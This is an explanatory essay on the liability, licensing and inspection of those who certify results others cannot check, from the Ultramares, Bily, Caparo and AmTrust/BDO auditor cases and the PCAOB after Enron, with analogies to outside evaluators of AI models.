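# Legal liability and professional regulation of those who certify results others cannot check, from financial auditors to AI evaluators

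## What makes a certificate of hidden results believable

An attestation is a signed statement by an outside party that a claim or result is correct, made for people who cannot check it themselves. Auditors sign attestations about company accounts, credit rating agencies about bonds, and technical inspectors about dams and medical implants. AI evaluators, outside organisations that test AI companies' models, have begun to do something similar. Suppose an evaluator states that a new model passed a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The evaluator keeps the questions secret because a developer who had them could train the model to pass. It also keeps the scores secret because they might show an attacker where the model is most useful.

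A stranger who reads that statement sees a conclusion and a signature. Whether they have reason to believe it depends on how good the tests were and on what happens to the evaluator if the statement is false. Financial auditing has the longest experience with such consequences, and NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from an agency of the US Department of Commerce, treats auditing as the obvious model for AI. Under that model, one body writes the standards, an independent certified professional checks the business against them, and a supervisor registers, inspects and disciplines the professionals. In the United States, the supervisor is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

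### What an attestor can lose

An attestor is whoever signs an attestation. A relying party is someone who acts on it without having commissioned it, such as an investor who buys shares after reading an audit report or a hospital that installs a model after reading the evaluator's statement. A clean opinion is an attestation that reports no material problem, and it is nearly always what the client wants. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that companies hire, pay and sometimes fire their own auditors, while the people the auditor ostensibly represents do none of these things.

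Four possible losses weigh against the client's fee, and the first is damages. Someone who lost money by relying on a false attestation can sue, but usually has to prove negligence, which is failure to take the care a competent professional would take, without intent to deceive. The court must first find that the certifier owed that person a duty of care, a legal obligation without which a negligence claim fails, so an evaluator who does terrible work may still not be liable to a stranger who relied on it.

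An attestor may also lose a licence, which is the state's permission to do the work. Licensing often comes with inspection, in which a body with legal access to the confidential evidence reviews the attestor's finished work. The inspectors read the working papers, the attestor's confidential record of the tests done and the evidence seen. Accreditation is weaker because a recognised body confirms that a certifier is competent and impartial, but usually without the legal force of a licence. A certifier who loses accreditation may therefore be free to keep working for any remaining customers.

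That leaves reputation and future fees, which are hard to separate because an attestor with a bad reputation loses money mainly by losing clients. But future fees also give the attestor a reason to please the current client, who wants a clean opinion today and is offering next year's work as well.

### When a false opinion pays

Most writers on these sanctions start from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's theory. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) asks when the law should punish people who neither commit misconduct nor profit much from it but could have prevented it. Kraakman defines gatekeeper liability as falling on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. For example, a company that wants to sell shares on false accounts needs an auditor's signature, so the auditor can stop the sale by refusing to sign. According to the standard view, as described in *AI Gatekeepers*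 (Langenbucher, 2026), gatekeepers are good targets for the law because they usually have less to gain from the misconduct than their clients and more to lose.

The strategy has known weaknesses. In a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, Kraakman (1998) wrote that it depends partly on the gatekeeper's assets and expertise, and that against deliberate wrongdoing it depends largely on how easily the wrongdoer can bypass an honest gatekeeper and find a pliable one. A developer who may choose any evaluator, or release a model without evaluation, can easily avoid an honest evaluator.

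Behind the theory lies a model of a rational attestor, which Laby, in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, describes as one for whom the expected liability or reputational harm exceeds the benefit in fees. Written out, a dishonest clean opinion pays when

G > p(L + V + R)

Here G is the gain from signing, and p is the chance that someone discovers the opinion was false. After discovery, the attestor loses L in damages, V from losing the licence, and R in future fees because of a damaged reputation. Each dollar should be counted only once, so R should exclude any fees already counted in V as lost with the licence.

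An evaluator might gain $2 million from a false opinion and lose a total of $10 million if it is discovered. If the probability of discovery, p, is 0.3, the expected loss is $3 million, which is more than the gain. If p is 0.02, the expected loss is only $200,000, and signing is very profitable. The break-even point is p = 0.2. To deter the same evaluator at p = 0.02 by punishment alone, the losses would have to exceed $100 million.

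Actual values of p are hard to find, but there is some evidence from auditing. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) examined 533 cases in which companies had misrepresented their financial statements and found that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, charged the auditor in 93, or 17%. With the numbers above, a p of 17% would be slightly too low to deter. This figure is a rough guide at best. The true value for complicit auditors may be higher, because many of the auditors in these cases were presumably fooled themselves and the count leaves out private lawsuits. It may also be lower, because p has to include frauds that were never discovered, and the study covers only those that were.

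Economists usually respond to a low p by recommending a proportionally higher penalty, and Kraakman reports that advice for corporate crime. But the penalty soon exceeds what a certifier can pay. An evaluator with $5 million in assets and no insurance cannot pay $100 million, whatever the court awards.

The person who signs a certificate may also not bear the consequences if it is wrong. Partnoy, in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, notes that junior staff on annual bonuses have an incentive to pursue this year's profit even if it damages the firm's reputation, and that they are expensive to monitor. Partnoy also objects more broadly that scholars assume without argument that bankers and auditors will tell the truth to protect their reputations, though the same scholars would never assume this of the companies those gatekeepers serve. A gatekeeper can use up its reputation for profit, as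 it can any other asset.

### Other clients as a bond

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality* and a companion paper of the same year, gave an account of where the reputational stake comes from and why some auditors have more of it. As Simunic and Stein (1986) describe the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, the first audit of a new client costs the most because the auditor's staff are still learning how the business works. Competing firms bid below that first-year cost and expect to recover the loss later, when the work is cheaper. The later surplus is a quasi-rent that the auditor loses if the client switches to another firm, which gives the client leverage over the auditor.

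But the auditor earns a similar surplus from each of its other clients, and may lose those surpluses if the clients learn that it distorted a report. Together, the surpluses act as a "collateral bond" against cheating. Since a bigger firm has more to lose, DeAngelo concluded that audit quality rises with firm size.

In a simplified case, an auditor has n clients, each worth the same in future surplus, and a dishonest report has probability p of being discovered. An honest report loses the auditor one client for certain, while a dishonest one keeps that client but loses all n if it is discovered. Honesty therefore pays only if n is greater than 1/p. The auditor needs four clients at p = 0.3 and fifty-one at p = 0.02. An auditor with more clients has more to lose from discovery, which is why Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats a spread of fee income across clients as the main private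 safeguard of an auditor's work. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so an evaluator who works for them alone will never have fifty-one clients.

Simunic and Stein had doubts about the mechanism. Nobody had demonstrated that the learning curve was significant, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a problem very vague. (A bond gives an auditor a reason to report what it finds. It is less clear why it should make the auditor better at finding.)

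*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) is the best direct test among early studies of whether auditors go easy on clients whose fees they depend on. It used 1996 data on the largest US audit firms and looked at local offices, where a single client matters more. Measured by the sales of the companies audited, no client made up as much as 0.2% of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received a going-concern report, the auditor's warning of substantial doubt that a company will last another year. Auditors were more likely to issue one to a client that made up a larger share of the office's business. They also allowed those clients less discretion in their accounts.

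Reynolds and Francis attribute this to fear of lawsuits and lost reputation, and they cite earlier evidence that audit offices had more trouble keeping and winning clients after the SEC judged their audits deficient. This is decent evidence that the right-hand side of the inequality can outweigh the left. But the setting was favourable, because when a company goes bankrupt a few months after a clean opinion, everybody can see that the warning was missing, whereas no equivalent event exposes a false statement about a secret test.

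### What the reader learns

To those who rely on it, a certificate is evidence. Simunic and Stein argue that an auditor's brand name leads readers to apply Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, to their estimate of the chance that the accounts contain a material error. The rule works the same way for AI models.

Imagine 1,000 AI models, of which 900 are safe and 100 are not. If the evaluator gives every one of them a clean opinion, 90% of the models with clean opinions are safe. A reader who was 90% confident before is 90% confident after and has learned nothing. Now suppose that every safe model gets a clean opinion but only one unsafe model in ten does. The evaluator then issues 910 clean opinions, 900 of them for safe models, and the reader's confidence goes from 90% to about 99%. In general, if s is the share of models that are safe and q the share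 of unsafe models that get a clean opinion anyway,

P(safe | clean opinion) = s / (s + (1 − s)q)

How believable the certificate is depends on q, which the reader does not know and, with the scores hidden, cannot estimate from the evaluator's record. A reader who does not know the evaluator can still sometimes see its incentives. If G exceeds p(L + V + R), a self-interested evaluator will sign whatever the client wants, and the reader should assume that q is close to 1. Many evaluators would be honest anyway, out of conscience or because they care about the risks, but such a reader cannot tell which ones.

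An honest certifier can also have a high q. In the second of the 1981 papers, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. An auditor who finds the breach and stays silent is dishonest, but one who never finds it may have been careless, or careful but unlucky. If an honest evaluator's tests catch only half of the unsafe models, the evaluator will pass the other fifty, and the reader's confidence will rise only to about 95%.

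A careless attestor saves the cost of the work left out and does not know that the opinion is false; usually it isn't. Suppose an evaluator can save $200,000 by skipping a round of tests that would have caught any unsafe model, and one model in ten is unsafe. At p = 0.3 and $10 million in losses, the expected cost of skipping the tests is $300,000, so they are worth running. At p = 0.02 the expected cost is only $20,000, so skipping them saves the evaluator money.

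A good record is also poor evidence of careful work. If 900 of 1,000 models are sound, an evaluator who signs a favorable opinion on every one without opening any will be right 900 times. Real audits show a similar gap between accuracy and care. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, a rate the board's chair called "unacceptably high", yet *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) concludes that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. It estimates the market value lost around major corrections of accounts at about 0.025% of the annual average. Both findings can be true if most companies' accounts are sound to begin with, or if companies take more care because they expect an audit. Reviewers can catch careless work by reading the working papers, but they will miss most of it if they wait for opinions to turn out wrong.

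### Why secrecy weakens the threat

The probability p is the chance that someone discovers the opinion was false, multiplied by the chance that they can then show the attestor knew or should have known. If each chance is one in five, p is 0.04.

Secrecy weakens both factors. Partnoy explains that a good reputation gains its value after the sale, when buyers check whether they got what the seller promised. If they can't check even then, sellers have an incentive to "milk" their reputations by cutting quality while charging the same price. Buyers can then only guess how good the average attestor is, so each attestor gains by being a little laxer than average, and the market for certificates breaks down. Partnoy thought this a serious problem for securities, where investors at least have a noisy share price to look at. Those who rely on a secret capability test have less evidence. A year without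 a disaster could mean that the model is safe, or that it is unsafe and nobody has misused it yet. If a disaster does happen, the evaluator can say that the test was sound and the misuse unforeseeable, and no outsider can rerun the test to find out.

Langenbucher adds that the specialist firms now entering AI compliance have not yet built reputations like those of the established auditors. They have less to lose even if someone catches them.

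Lawsuits have a similar problem. A plaintiff who has to prove negligence must show what the evaluator did and what a competent one would have done, and the evidence of what the evaluator did is in the working papers. For securities, Partnoy proposed avoiding that inquiry by having the gatekeeper agree in advance to pay a fixed share, perhaps 10%, of any fraud damages the issuer pays, however careful the gatekeeper had been. Courts would then not have to judge the quality of the work, but someone would still have to establish the fraud. Langenbucher also argues that strict liability of this kind is inadequate for AI gatekeepers.

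Eckstein and Shapira (2024) argue that public enforcers should give companies credit for hiring outside experts to improve their legal compliance only where those experts face a meaningful threat of liability or, at minimum, transparency. Publishing a secret test would ruin it, so transparency here has to mean confidential access for someone who works for neither the developer nor the evaluator: an inspector, a court that can order disclosure under seal, or a second evaluator with the right to repeat the work. Suppose an inspector picks three in ten of an evaluator's finished jobs at random, and can recognise a false opinion from complete and honest working papers. Then p, the chance of detection, is at least 0.3 while the test stays secret, and a loss of $10 million if caught is enough to deter the evaluator who stood to gain $2 million.

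## Who can sue an auditor, from Ultramares to the BDO case

Most people who lose money on a false audit report have no contract with the auditor. The client's own managers often wrote the false figures, and the client may be bankrupt by the time anyone finds out, leaving the auditor as the only party with money. Lenders and shareholders can sue the auditor for negligence only if it owed them a duty of care. Courts in the United States and England have defined the limits of that duty in several different ways since Ultramares, a 1931 New York case about a rubber importer.

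### Thirty-two copies of a balance sheet

In January 1924 Fred Stern & Co., which imported rubber on borrowed money, hired the accountants Touche, Niven & Co. to certify its balance sheet for the end of 1923. The accountants knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks and other lenders, and they supplied thirty-two signed, numbered copies. Nobody told them who would read the copies or how much they might lend. The balance sheet showed a net worth of $1,070,715, but Stern was insolvent, and the people running it had filled the books with fake customer debts.

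One copy went to Ultramares, a finance company that would not lend to Stern without a certified balance sheet. Ultramares made a series of loans, and the last three, in December 1924, totaled $165,000. Stern went bankrupt on January 2, 1925. Ultramares sued the accountants, and a jury awarded it $187,576 for negligence.

The evidence of carelessness in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* was strong. According to Cardozo (1931), after a junior accountant finished entering Stern's December sales in the ledger, a Stern employee wrote another $706,843 of invented sales below the total. The accountant assumed the new line was correct, added it in and left the checking for later, but apparently nobody ever did it. The entry had no support in the company's journal, and the seventeen invoices behind it had no shipping numbers. The accountants had also found and corrected $303,863 of errors in an inventory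 of $347,219. When they learned that Stern had pledged the same customer debts to as many as four banks at once, they accepted its explanation.

Touche argued in its defence that it had relied on sampling. Its staff had examined about 200 invoices, though the firm did not assert that any of the seventeen were among them. Cardozo, the chief judge of New York's highest court, thought that sampling was probably good enough for entries that had reached the books in the ordinary way, but that it was inadequate for an entry that nobody had traced to any other record.

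The audit was careless, but the verdict could stand only if the accountants owed Ultramares a duty of care, and Cardozo held that they did not. Otherwise, he reasoned, a single slip might expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the case with *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weight was wrong, the buyer overpaid, and the court held the weighers liable. The main purpose of the weighers' work was to inform that buyer, whereas Touche's balance sheet was for Stern to use as it liked.

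Cardozo also argued that a duty for auditors would spread to lawyers who certify bonds and to companies that insure title to land, and he thought a change that large should be left to the legislature. He doubted that a businessman who receives a certificate free of charge expects more from it than honesty.

Touche did, however, owe honesty to every lender who saw the certificate. The certificate stated as fact that the balance sheet agreed with Stern's books, and added an opinion that it gave a true view of the company's condition. If the accountants had never checked, they had claimed knowledge they did not have, which counted as fraud even if they believed the statement. The opinion could also be fraudulent if its grounds were too flimsy for the accountants to have believed it. Cardozo therefore ruled against the firm on this point and ordered a new trial on fraud. Carelessness alone would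 not prove fraud, but a jury could infer fraud from gross carelessness.

### How far the liability could run

The fear of liability for an indeterminate amount had some basis. If all thirty-two copies had gone to lenders who each lost $165,000, the accountants would have owed $5.28 million for one audit of a company with a supposed net worth of $1.07 million. The duration of liability was also a problem, since Ultramares was still lending in December on figures from the previous December.

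But there were limits that Cardozo did not discuss. The accountants had numbered the copies themselves, and lenders cannot lose more than they lend. An auditor who knows a client's size has some idea of how much it can borrow. Shares are harder because they change hands, and every buyer who paid too much may have a claim. (Each of those buyers also overpaid a seller, who gained what the buyer lost, so the damages could greatly exceed the harm to investors as a group.)

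Cardozo's ruling on fraud also weakens the argument. He accepted that accountants owe honesty to the same open-ended class of readers, so the size of the class cannot by itself be a reason to refuse a claim. The better version of the argument seems to be that liability for negligence could be out of proportion to the mistake. An accountant can avoid liability for fraud by not lying, but even a careful firm that audits hundreds of companies will eventually make a mistake, and that one mistake might cost more than the firm has. This argument has less force if the auditor knows the likely exposure in advance and can charge or insure for it. Later rules differ mainly in how much the auditor has to know.

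Cardozo limited his reasoning to words that cause financial loss, and claims against certifiers for physical injury have followed a separate course.

### Three rules and one lender

New York's own rule softened over the years into what lawyers call near-privity, privity being the direct relationship between parties to a contract. *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* (Lucas, 1992), a California Supreme Court decision that surveys the competing rules, quotes the version that New York's highest court settled on in 1985. Someone outside the contract can sue for negligence only if the accountants knew that the report would be used for a particular purpose, knew which party would rely on it, and did something that linked them to that party and showed they understood that it would rely on the report. Meetings and frequent direct contact with a lender were enough, but in a later case a single unsolicited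 phone call from the lender was not.

The most popular alternative comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of US law that is not binding but that courts often adopt. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information to guide others in business is liable only to the limited group of people whom the supplier means to guide or knows the client means to guide. Those people must also have lost money in the transaction the supplier had in mind or one substantially like it.

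Under the Restatement, an auditor can be liable to someone whose name it never knew. In one illustration, a client tells the auditor that it needs the audit for a $50,000 bank loan and names one bank, but then borrows from another. The auditor is still liable to the second bank. But an auditor who agreed that only one named bank would get the report is not liable to others, and an auditor who did a routine annual audit for no stated purpose is usually not liable to any outsider. William Prosser, who drafted the section, admitted that he was not entirely satisfied with the wording, said he believed his advisers were not either, and invited anyone to improve it.

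The broadest rule came from New Jersey's highest court in *Rosenblum v. Adler* (1983). It held that auditors owed a duty of care to anyone who received the accounts from the company for a proper business purpose and relied on them for that purpose, provided the auditors should reasonably have foreseen such recipients. The judges reasoned that auditors already had insurance against investors' claims under federal law and could probably extend it. They expected the threat of lawsuits to make audits more thorough, and the audited company, its shareholders and its customers to bear the extra cost.

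In 1992, Lucas counted at least nine states with some form of near-privity and at least seventeen state and federal decisions endorsing section 552. Only three state high courts, those of New Jersey, Wisconsin and Mississippi, had backed foreseeability.

Suppose Marlow Bank lends $2 million to a toy maker after reading its audited accounts. A competent auditor would have noticed that many of the sales were fictitious. The toy maker collapses and Marlow recovers nothing. The answers below are for Marlow's negligence claim against the auditor under each rule.

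| What happened before the loan | Near-privity | Section 552 | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor did a routine annual audit, and the toy maker gave Marlow a copy | No | No | Yes |
| The toy maker told the auditor it needed the audit for a $2 million bank loan but named no bank | No | Yes | Yes |
| The toy maker also named Marlow, but the auditor had no dealings with the bank | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
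| The auditor met Marlow's loan officer to go through the report for the loan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a routine audit, Marlow got its copy from another lender | No | No | No |

The auditor's carelessness and the bank's loss are the same in every row. Under section 552, whether the bank can recover $2 million depends on whether the client told the auditor what the audit was for. Howard Wiener, a California judge who had proposed a foreseeability rule, complained that this made liability depend on chance. Lucas answered that an auditor who knows about a $2 million loan can judge the risk before accepting the work. That is a fair answer, but the rule also gives auditors a good reason not to ask what the audit is for.

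The last row is a problem for New Jersey's rule, because a bank that gets the report from another lender is just as foreseeable as one that gets it from the company. Lucas objected that the New Jersey court had given no principled reason for the difference, and had made liability depend on how the client distributes the report, which the auditor cannot control.

### Osborne Computer and Fidelity

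*Bily* arose from the collapse of Osborne Computer, which made the first portable personal computer for the mass market. Its sales had reached $10 million a month by the autumn of 1982. Investors put money in ahead of a planned public offering, including the director Robert Bily, who paid $1.5 million for shares. Arthur Young gave a clean opinion on the 1982 accounts, which showed a profit of $69,000 on sales of more than $68 million, and delivered 100 printed copies to the company. Osborne was bankrupt by September 1983.

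The investors' expert found more than forty deficiencies in the audit and thought the small reported profit should have been a loss of more than $3 million. Before Arthur Young signed its opinion, a senior auditor at the firm had identified $1.3 million of unrecorded liabilities. The auditor had also recommended telling the board about weaknesses in the company's accounting controls, but the auditor's superiors did not follow the recommendation. The jury rejected the claims of fraud and negligent misrepresentation but found Arthur Young professionally negligent and awarded about $4.3 million.

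The California Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to two. It held that only the client can sue an auditor for general negligence. Outsiders covered by section 552 may sue for negligent misrepresentation, a narrower claim that the auditor made a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. Lucas gave three reasons.

One concern in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co* was that an auditor's liability would be out of proportion to its fault. The client writes the accounts, controls most of the evidence and decides who receives the report, yet after a bankruptcy the auditor faces claims for all the money anyone lent or invested. The auditor's part in the loss may also be small. The investors in *Bily* were insiders and venture capitalists seeking a quick profit, and the court doubted that news of a $3 million loss would have put them off. Kennard, dissenting, pointed to the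 100 copies and to errors that a reasonably careful audit would have caught.

Lucas also argued that lenders and investors can protect themselves by checking the accounts, commissioning their own audit, asking for better terms or insisting that the auditor report to them directly. This is reasonable advice for a bank with $2 million at stake, but much less so for someone with a few shares. It would also be little help with a secret AI test, because a hospital cannot repeat a test it is not allowed to see. The hospital could still ask the evaluator to address the report to it, which would bring the hospital closer to the bean buyer's position.

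The remaining reason was about deterrence. Lucas wrote that nobody had pointed the court to any empirical data showing that wider liability improves audits, and borrowed an argument from the legal economist Daniel Fischel that it might not. What makes an auditor careful is the *difference* in the chance of being held liable. If c is that chance after careless work, k the chance after careful work, and D the damages, then care saves the auditor

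(c − k) × D

With D at $10 million, c at 10% and k at 2%, careful work saves $800,000. If juries blame the auditor almost every time a client fails, k might be 9%, and careful work saves only $100,000. The auditor then expects to pay $900,000 even after working carefully, and may refuse to audit young companies.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that courts are bad at telling careful work from careless work. Lucas thought few audits would survive a hostile review with hindsight. He may have been right, but the court had no figures for this either. Its prediction that audits would become more expensive and scarcer rested on commentators' reasoning, as did the New Jersey court's prediction that audits would improve.

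England had reached a similar position two years earlier, when the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). The audited company, Fidelity, made electrical equipment. Its shares had fallen from 143p to 63p in three months after disappointing results. Caparo started buying Fidelity shares in June 1984, held 29.9% by early July and then took over the company. It said it had relied on audited accounts that showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The courts were deciding whether Caparo would have a claim if the audit had been careless, which had not been established.

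The trial judge rejected Caparo's claim. The Court of Appeal said that Caparo had a claim as a shareholder but not as an outside investor, and the House of Lords rejected both. Under the Lords' ruling, a careless statement creates liability for financial loss only when the speaker gives it to a known recipient for a specific, known purpose and the recipient relies on it for that purpose. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could act together at the general meeting, for instance by questioning the directors, and not to help anyone decide whether to buy more shares.

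A Fidelity shareholder who bought more shares in reliance on the auditors' report had no claim, even though the law required the auditors to report to shareholders and they could have guessed that a bidder might appear. In a passage quoted by the student law site SuperLawGH, Lord Bridge thought a wider duty would give the whole world an "unwarranted entitlement" to expertise it had not paid for.

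The free-rider point is weaker than it looks, because companies often want a clean opinion so that they can show it to outside readers. Lucas acknowledged that a clean opinion from a large firm is often an admission ticket to venture capital. In 1984 the US Supreme Court declined to give auditors' working papers the protection given to lawyers' papers, reasoning that an auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors, stockholders and the investing public. Under *Bily*, though, most of that public cannot sue the auditor for carelessness.

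### What changes when a company sells shares to the public

Congress took a different approach for securities sold to the public. Before such a sale, a company files a registration statement with the SEC. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the securities sue if that statement contained an important falsehood or omission. They can sue, among others, any accountant who agreed to be named as having certified part of the statement, but only over that part.

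Under section 11, the auditor has to prove that it made a reasonable investigation, had reasonable grounds to believe that the accounts were true, and did believe it. The buyer does not have to prove that the auditor was careless. If the evidence about the quality of the audit is evenly balanced, the auditor therefore loses, though it would win an ordinary negligence case. An auditor that kept poor working papers will also struggle to prove that it did the work, because those papers are the record of it.

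Section 11 also deals with most of Cardozo's fears. Only buyers of the registered securities can sue, they can recover only what they lost, and the total cannot exceed the amount of the offering. An auditor whose client is raising $320 million knows before agreeing to be named that its liability under Section 11 cannot exceed that amount.

Most share trading, however, takes place long after an offering, and investors then usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud. They must prove that a statement was false and important, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. They must also prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or recklessness close to it, so careless auditing is not enough. Since 1995 the complaint itself has had to state specific facts that support a strong inference of scienter, one at least as convincing as any innocent explanation,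 and outsiders rarely know such facts about an audit.

### BDO's unfinished audit

*New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024) concerned an auditor whose secrets became public. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, decided the case after reversing its initial position.

AmTrust, a large insurer, announced in April 2017 that five years of its results were wrong. It had recorded much of its income from extended warranties at the time of sale, when it should have spread it over the life of each contract, and it had booked some bonuses in the wrong year. It had overstated its 2015 net income by 11.56%. The accounting firm BDO USA had given a clean opinion on the 2013 accounts, including the usual statement that BDO had followed the PCAOB's auditing standards.

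According to the investors who sued, that sentence was false. They alleged that BDO's partners signed the opinion before the team had finished the audit, and signed some working papers without reading them. By their account, staff loaded unfinished documents into the firm's software to get the right time stamp, came back later to do some of the work, and then decided that the opinion needed no change. The investors also alleged that the SEC later found two partners had violated the PCAOB's standards. The public learned about the unfinished work from a *Wall Street Journal* article in April 2017, three years after the opinion, and AmTrust's shares fell.

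Nothing had been proved at that stage, so the court assumed the allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to fraud. In August 2023 the Second Circuit said they would not, because the false statement was not material, meaning it would not have been important to a reasonable investor. The court called the certification "so general" that nobody would depend on it, and said the investors had shown no link between the skipped work and the errors in AmTrust's accounts. The judges added that some audit opinions might be material, given the right facts.

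Bloomberg Law's *SEC Urges Second Circuit to Reconsider AmTrust, BDO Fraud Ruling* (2024) reported that the SEC had asked the court to reconsider its decision and protect the agency's power to hold auditors accountable for rubber-stamp reviews. In October 2024 the Second Circuit reversed its position in an amended opinion. It held that although the wording might be standard, BDO could not have given a clean opinion without it, and the absence of a clean opinion would have warned investors of possible trouble. The court also held that investors did not need to connect the unfinished audit to any particular error.

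The second opinion is more convincing. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 companies have sound accounts and that all of them get a clean opinion, as do 10 of the 20 with unsound accounts. A clean opinion then raises a reader's confidence that a company's accounts are sound only from 98% to just under 99%, but a company without one is certain to have unsound accounts. A standard sentence can seem uninformative because nearly every company has it, yet readers can still learn a lot from its absence.

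The judges also held that the investors had alleged enough to show recklessness, since people at BDO had allegedly known that the audit fell short and concealed it. The court dismissed the fraud claims against AmTrust's executives because their accounting could have been an honest or negligent mistake. BDO was in more danger of a fraud verdict than the people responsible for the wrong numbers because it had allegedly lied about its own work.

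Touche had been in much the same position, because its 1924 certificate stated that it had examined Stern's accounts and that the balance sheet agreed with them. When a certificate describes what the certifier did, a party who relied on it can try to prove that description false, even if nobody can show that the final conclusion was wrong. That party still needs evidence, which in the BDO case came from a newspaper and a regulator.

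Section 11 would have been easier for the investors because it did not require them to show intent. They lost that claim against BDO because their lawyers had challenged its dismissal only in a footnote to their opening brief, and the court treated this as giving up the claim.

BDO asked the US Supreme Court to decide whether a false statement about following professional standards is always material, or whether investors must link it to actual errors in the accounts. The Court refused to hear the case on October 6, 2025, according to King & Spalding's law firm bulletin *Supreme Court Denies Audit Firm's Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025). The amended opinion therefore stands in the Second Circuit, and the claim against BDO went back to the trial court. In September 2025, the investors had asked that court to let them proceed as three groups, according to *AmTrust Investors Seek Class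 Cert. After 2nd Circ. Revival* (Perera, 2025). Buyers in AmTrust's 2015 and 2016 offerings also have a partial settlement of $19 million, listed in Kessler Topaz's *AmTrust Financial Services, Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*.

BDO has since failed to get another suit dismissed. King & Spalding's *District of Delaware Denies BDO Motion to Dismiss Section 10(b) Claim* (2025) describes the case, in which investors who bought shares in connection with a merger say that accounts BDO had audited misdescribed some of the target company's share transactions. A magistrate judge had recommended dismissing the suit, but the district judge let it go ahead in December 2025.

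### Whether investors value the right to sue

The fall in AmTrust's shares after the newspaper article suggests that investors cared about the audit, but it is hard to know why. They might have trusted the accounts less, and AmTrust had corrected five years of results that same month. They might also have valued the audit partly because it gave them someone to sue. Under what accounting researchers call the insurance hypothesis, the price of a share includes a small amount for the chance of recovering money from the auditor if the accounts turn out to be false.

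An auditor's collapse offers a way to test the insurance hypothesis. The bankruptcy of the accounting firm Laventhol & Horwath in 1990 did not change its clients' factories or customers, but it left their shareholders without a defendant who could pay. Menon and Williams (1994) found that those clients' share prices fell on the news, as the hypothesis predicts.

A fall could have other explanations. The bankruptcy may have made investors doubt the quality of Laventhol's past audits, and therefore the accounts. The clients also had to find and pay a new auditor, which perhaps delayed their results. If lost insurance was the cause, the fall should be largest where investors had the most to claim, such as at companies that had recently sold shares under section 11 and seen the price drop. Doubts about audit quality might affect some of the same companies, though, because young companies have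 little besides their accounts to show investors.

Even a clean result would show only that investors value a solvent defendant. It would not show whether the threat of a lawsuit makes auditors more careful, which is what the courts in New Jersey and California disagreed about. The finding that local audit offices were stricter with their largest clients is consistent with auditors fearing lawsuits, but fear for the firm's reputation would explain it equally well.

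Changes in state law are a better test of that. A California appeals court adopted a version of foreseeability in 1986 and *Bily* abolished it in 1992, so one could compare audits in California with audits elsewhere before and after each date. But auditors of listed companies faced federal claims throughout. The state rule mattered most for private companies, whose accounts are usually not public.

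## Licensing and inspection of auditors after Enron

Lawsuits begin after someone has lost money, and the people who lost it usually know little about how the auditor worked. Since 2003, auditors of US-listed companies have also had to open their working papers to inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whether or not anyone has lost money. Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and, soon afterwards, of its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

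### Andersen and peer review

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, a few weeks after it admitted overstating its profits since 1997. Its auditor, Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half for consulting and other work outside the audit. In October 2001, after the SEC began asking about Enron's accounts, Andersen staff shredded Enron documents in bulk. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

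The Enron case fits badly with the idea that auditors stay honest for fear of losing their other clients. Andersen audited more than 2,000 listed companies, and Enron supplied less than 1% of its revenue, so the firm as a whole stood to lose far more than Enron could pay it. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron had their own pay and careers to think about. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, the PCAOB's current chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, recalled reports from the time that local offices had become more independent and that head office struggled to enforce standards. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's in-house accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its work for the company.

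Before Enron collapsed, nobody outside the profession routinely checked Andersen's audits. Accounting firms had reviewed one another since 1977, and no large firm had ever failed a review. Deloitte passed Andersen in a review released in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. Reviewers generally left out audits that had led to litigation, so they missed the ones most likely to be bad. Through their trade association, the firms also funded the board that supervised peer review, and in 2000 the association refused to pay for that board's investigation into whether the big firms were independent of their clients. After Enron, few people still defended this arrangement, and the Senate passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act 99 to 0.

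### From the licence to the working papers

An auditor of a listed company needs permission from two sources. State boards of accountancy license individuals as certified public accountants (CPAs) once they meet education and experience requirements and pass a national exam. A state board can suspend or revoke a licence for incompetence or dishonesty, but it mostly acts on complaints.

The firm must also register with the PCAOB before it may audit a listed company. The board can revoke a firm's registration or bar an individual from such audits, but the state licence stays valid for other work unless the state also acts. In November 2026 the board revoked the registrations of 97 firms, its largest mass revocation, as O'Bannon (2026) reported in *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*.

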